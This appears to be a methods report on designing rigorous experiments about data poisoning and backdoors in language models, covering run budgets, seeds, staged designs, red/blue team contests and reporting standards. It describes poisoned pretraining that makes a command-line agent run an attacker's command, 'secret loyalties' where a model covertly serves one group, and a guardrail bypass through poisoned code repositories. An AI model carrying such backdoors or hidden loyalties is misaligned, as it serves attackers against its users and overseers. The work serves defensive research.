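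In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of Qwen3 models to make a command-line agent run an attacker's command. They counted the attack as successful on a prompt if any of 32 samples contained the command. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate (ASR) was 92.0% after clean SFT, 91.3% after clean DPO and 92.7% after clean GRPO. But when Sanderson and colleagues planted a backdoor during SFT, clean DPO or PPO brought its ASR close to zero.

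A plausible explanation is that the later training in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments worked directly against the planted behaviour. They had planted harmful answers, and the preference data taught the model to avoid harmful answers. Hu and colleagues' DPO stage drew on the same public dataset but had little to do with running commands. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. A persistence experiment should therefore include one kind of later training that penalises the type of behaviour planted and one that doesn't.

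The researcher should measure attack success rate (ASR) after every training stage. The models had a low ASR immediately after poisoned pretraining because they hadn't yet learned the chat format, and the backdoor emerged only after clean SFT. Someone who tested only after pretraining would have concluded that the attack had mostly failed.

Hu and colleagues trained every main poisoned model with three seeds, but the unpoisoned baselines and the lowest-dose models with only one. One seed is enough for the attack claim because the clean models never produced the command. Even a single run at a dose of 0.0005% can therefore show that the attack is possible at that dose, though not how often it works. A single clean run is weaker evidence for the claim that poison doesn't reduce capability. On one test, the poisoned 4B models scored 67.2% and the single clean model scored 64.6%. That 2.6-point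 advantage is presumably noise, and if so, noise could also hide a loss of the same size.

### A budget of 75 runs

For the defence claim, five arms, three families and five seeds make

$$5\times 3\times 5=75\ \text{runs}$$

for one attack at one dose. With three doses there would be 165, since only three of the five arms contain poison.

Suppose each run takes 200 GPU-hours at $2.50 an hour (invented figures). The 75 runs then take 15,000 GPU-hours and cost $37,500, which a modest grant could cover. If each run were as large as DeepSeek's R1-Zero run, all 75 would take about 7.6 million GPU-hours.

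If the between-run SD is 10 points, 75 runs are enough to detect a 20-point fall in ASR in each family, or a 10-point fall in the average over all three. Even if none of the 15 defended runs is compromised, the true share of compromised runs could still be 18%, so 75 runs are too few to show that the defence almost never fails.

### How to cut it

A staged design puts most of the compute into the conditions that matter. Suppose the researcher also has four versions of the attack to choose from. Testing all of them in full would take 210 runs. Here is a smaller plan:

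| Invented figures | Runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| SFT screen: 4 versions, 3 families, 2 seeds | 24 | 240 |
| RL on small models: 2 versions, 3 families, 2 seeds | 12 | 300 |
| Full-size RL pilot, no defence: 1 version, 3 families, 2 seeds | 6 | 1,200 |
| Confirmation in the most vulnerable family: 5 arms, 5 fresh seeds | 25 | 5,000 |
| Second family, poisoned with and without the defence: 5 fresh seeds | 10 | 2,000 |
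| Total | 77 | 8,740 |

Only 41 of these are full-size RL runs, and the plan takes 42% less compute than the 75-run design. Each saving gives something up.

**The SFT screen** can reject an attack that would have worked in RL. If there is a validation study, its false reassurance rate gives a rough estimate of how often this happens. As a partial check, one of the two versions that go on to small-model RL should be chosen at random from those that SFT rejected.

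**Small models** can put attacks in the right order and still badly understate them. Hu and colleagues' two main attacks had these success rates after GRPO:

| Model size | Attack with an everyday trigger | Attack with a rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4B | 92.7% | 10.5% |

A rule that excluded every attack below 20% on the smallest model would have dropped both attacks, including one that reached 93% on the largest. But the attacks ranked in the same order at all three model sizes, so a screen on small models should keep the top-ranked attacks rather than apply a fixed cut-off. These attacks poisoned pretraining data, and the ranking may be less stable across model sizes for poisoning in RL.

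Small models may also need more seeds. In Zheng and colleagues' coding experiments, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7 billion parameters and less than 0.5 at 32 billion. At 7 billion, the reward conditions ranked in the same order across all three seeds.

**The pilot** needs a rule for dropping conditions, written down before the pilot starts. For example, a family could leave the defence study if neither of its two pilot runs raises the ASR by at least 20 points. If the attack works in half of all runs in that family, this rule will wrongly drop the family 25% of the time. A third pilot seed would cut that to 12.5%. The paper should still report the dropped family and its ASRs, because a reader may care more about that family than about the defence.

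This rule suits a defence claim, since there is nothing to defend against where the attack fails. For a robustness claim, it would be a serious mistake to report only on the families where the attack failed. The researcher can instead save compute by stopping once too many runs are compromised. If the plan allows at most one compromised run out of 46, the claim fails at the second, and the remaining runs are unnecessary.

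Stopping individual runs early is riskier. Verma found that reward and evaluation scores lagged changes inside the model by roughly 50 to 100 steps in his runs, so he could conclude almost nothing from ten flat steps. He advises measuring the lag on one's own setup first. It is safer to stop a poisoned run only when it crashes or fails to learn its ordinary task, not because its ASR is still low.

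**Confirmation** must use new training seeds, because the family and the attack were selected for their high ASRs in the pilot. The paper should report the pilot runs but exclude them from the confirmatory average. Because the plan targets the most vulnerable family, it can't provide an unbiased estimate of the average over families. Without a sham defence in the second family, the results can show that the ASR fell there but not that the defence's own mechanism caused the drop.

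### When a group can afford one large run

A group with compute for a single large run should use it for an attack claim and compare the model's answers with and without the trigger. If the attack fails, the group should report only that one attempt failed.

Smaller runs beforehand make the large one more informative. The group could train three smaller models from the same family with five seeds each, use the results to predict an interval for the large model's attack success rate (ASR), and publish the prediction before starting the large run. That run can then contradict the predicted trend, though a single match wouldn't confirm it.

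Putting several backdoors in the same run can provide another kind of control. Suppose the group prepares ten unrelated trigger-behaviour pairs and randomly chooses five to include in the training data. If the finished model responds more strongly to all five included triggers than to any of the others, the probability of this happening by chance is one in 252. This is strong evidence that the poison caused the responses in that run. It isn't evidence about other runs, because something unusual about one run could affect all five backdoors, and the backdoors may interfere with each other.

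Jordan and colleagues argue more generally for controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. In their survey of RL papers from the 2022 NeurIPS conference, 91% of the empirical papers compared performance, while about 35% contained such experiments. They argue that researchers with any compute budget can find a worthwhile question about how an algorithm works. A group with one large poisoning run could study how often the model samples the planted behaviour, when reward first reinforces it, and whether the ASR rises soon afterwards.

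### The order of work

1. Write the claim, including the attacker's access, the outcome, the margin and the rule for choosing checkpoints.
2. Run one training step on every model. When Verma tried to move his search agent from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B, training crashed on the first step because his software didn't support the newer architecture. No change of RL settings fixed it, and he went back to the older model. A study that promises three families should discover this before it fixes its design.
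3. Measure the judge's error rates and how often each starting model already shows the behaviour.
4. Confirm that the positive control works.
5. Do the screens and the pilot, and apply the rule for dropping conditions.
6. Freeze the plan for the confirmatory runs, with the number of seeds and the main analysis, and store a dated copy somewhere public.
7. Run the arms in random order across machines. If all the clean runs come first and somebody then updates the software, the update will look like an effect of the poison.
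8. Score all models with the same script, preferably without the scorer knowing which arm each came from.

Step 6 leaves room for further analysis, as long as the paper labels it exploratory.

### What funders and researchers ask for

The framework from Fendley and colleagues is the closest thing to a reporting standard for poisoning. It has six metrics: attack success, clean performance, efficiency (how much an attack achieves per poisoned sample), persistence, whether the poisoned examples are correctly labelled, and stealth. Its four specifications cover the poisoned data, the trigger, the planted behaviour and whether the attacker controls training. They found few standard metrics across tasks. The framework is a good basis for a methods section, but none of its metrics measures variation between training runs.

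The most detailed research agenda is Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its publisher labels a rough research note. It is mainly about secret loyalties, where an AI system covertly works for one person or group, either always or only when given a password. According to the note, such attacks could become catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research. It recommends starting research now to develop defences in advance, forecast when the attacks will become feasible, and find out which security measures companies should build first.

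Forethought proposes contests between a red team that poisons a model and a blue team that tries to detect the poisoning. The blue team's methods stay frozen while the red team searches for an attack that gets past them. If the red team can't find one, it gets more power, such as being able to add large amounts of poison at any point in training or inspect the model midway. Once an attack succeeds, the red team's method stays frozen while the blue team improves its defence. If the defence still fails, the blue team gets more power too.

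How the contest starts depends on a company's security:

| | Company's security measures | Suggested share of new research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Audits models, prevents anyone from swapping a deployed model, and keeps tamper-proof records of all training data | about 40% |
| Plan B | The same, without the data records | about 55% |
| Plan C | Audits models only | about 5% |

Plan B gets the largest share because the risk is higher without data records, and companies are most likely to lack those records if superhuman AI arrives within a few years. Plan C gets little because an attacker could replace the deployed model, which no training defence can prevent.

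This loop would benefit from the same statistical care as any other poisoning study. The red team keeps trying until something works, so it should rerun its winning attack on fresh seeds to confirm the result. The blue team is supposed to succeed "reliably" before the next round, which takes more than a handful of wins to show. It should also audit the clean runs without knowing which models are poisoned, because otherwise it could win by flagging every model. Forethought's ideal result is a defence that also works against new attacks, so at least one attack should stay secret until the blue team has finished.

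In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) call for the US government to organise exercises in which private security companies try to poison frontier models. Such an exercise could provide evidence that attacks work at model sizes academic groups can't afford, but a few failed attempts would be weak evidence of robustness.

Funders mostly ask for valid measurement and don't prescribe designs. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* lists backdoors among the stress tests the funder wants to support. Schmidt Sciences' programme on trustworthy AI asks what evidence would justify relying on an evaluation and what would falsify the claim that it is reliable. According to Granted AI, a site that lists grants, common reasons for rejection include vague methods without concrete baselines and not stating what could be learned if the project failed. A proposal for a poisoning study can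 address these points by specifying the experimental arms, the number of runs and the planned wording for a negative result.

### What to report

- The result of every training run, including crashed, stopped and dropped runs, with its seed, final ASR and clean-task score.
- The poison dose as a count and as a share of a stated total, plus the number of passes over the data. For RL, also how often the model sampled the behaviour and how often it earned a reward.
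- The exact starting checkpoint, the training settings, and the versions of all software. Verma's records include the model revision, the GPU software and a fingerprint of the evaluation script.
- How the researchers sampled answers for evaluation. One of Verma's trained models was 16.7 points better than its baseline when it always chose the likeliest next token, and 23.6 points worse in thinking mode.
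- The judge's false-positive rate and sensitivity, with the number of labelled answers behind each.
- Which decisions the researchers made before seeing the results.
- Visible corrections. Verma recommends marking a withdrawn claim and explaining why, instead of quietly editing the number.

Most of this fits in one spreadsheet with a row per run. Releasing that spreadsheet lets other researchers calculate how much results vary between runs, even if they can't get the poisoned data.

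### Early warnings

One could object that standards like these would stop researchers from publishing warnings in time. Jordan and colleagues estimate that typical RL benchmark comparisons would need at least 20 to 50 times more compute to run enough seeds for reliable intervals. A small group that finds a dangerous attack may not have that compute, and attackers won't wait for the group to get it. Other useful warnings involve no experiment, so running five seeds would add little to them. For example, Banerjee and Aarne describe a security researcher who placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1, after which users could get past the model's safety guardrails.

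A warning is a claim that an attack can work, and for a backdoor the recommended minimum is one poisoned run and one clean run. The stricter requirements apply to claims that an attack is reliable, that a defence works or that a method is safe. A researcher with one successful run can publish immediately and describe it as one run.

Careful wording matters because readers outside the field generalise quickly. From Souly and colleagues' result with 250 poisoned documents, Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a small number of samples can poison models "of any size", although that study tested nothing above 13 billion parameters. They also cite it in support of the claim that larger models are more vulnerable, which it didn't find. (The SFT study by Bowen and colleagues, which they cite too, did.)

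The objection is stronger for always-on behaviour, where even an attack claim needs about ten runs, and for early signs that RL is more vulnerable than SFT, which need many more. Researchers should still be able to publish such results as preliminary. NeurIPS (2026) has a submission category called "Concept & Feasibility" for ideas too large to validate in a single paper, but its guidelines require strong support for the claims and a high degree of novelty. A modest early warning may therefore fit better in a workshop paper or a preprint. Under the same guidelines, a negative result must be more than an experiment that didn't turn out as hoped, so a paper that reports a failed attack needs to explain the failure, for example by showing that the model sampled the behaviour and earned reward for it but didn't learn it.

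### A referee's checklist

A referee should first use the title and abstract to decide which of the five claims the paper makes, then apply only the requirements for that claim. For most problems, narrowing the claim's wording is a reasonable alternative to running more experiments.

| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Did the paper train with RL? | The claim is about SFT, and the title should make that clear. |
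| Is the number of independent training runs clear for every arm? | Assume one run per arm, and accept only an attack claim. |
| Did the attack work somewhere in the same pipeline? | A low ASR is not evidence of robustness. |
| Does the paper report all runs, with a checkpoint rule that is the same for every arm? | The best results may be luck, so ask for the rest. |
| Did the defence beat a sham, against an attacker who knew about the defence? | The paper can report a lower ASR but can't credit the defence's mechanism. |
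| Did RL and SFT use the same models, similar poison and comparable progress on the clean task? | Remove the comparison. |
| Does a claim of "no effect" come with an interval and a margin? | Replace it with "we did not detect an effect". |
| Does the claim name the families, sizes and doses tested? | Add them to the abstract. |
| Did people check the judge on answers from the poisoned models? | Treat small differences in ASR as unproven. |
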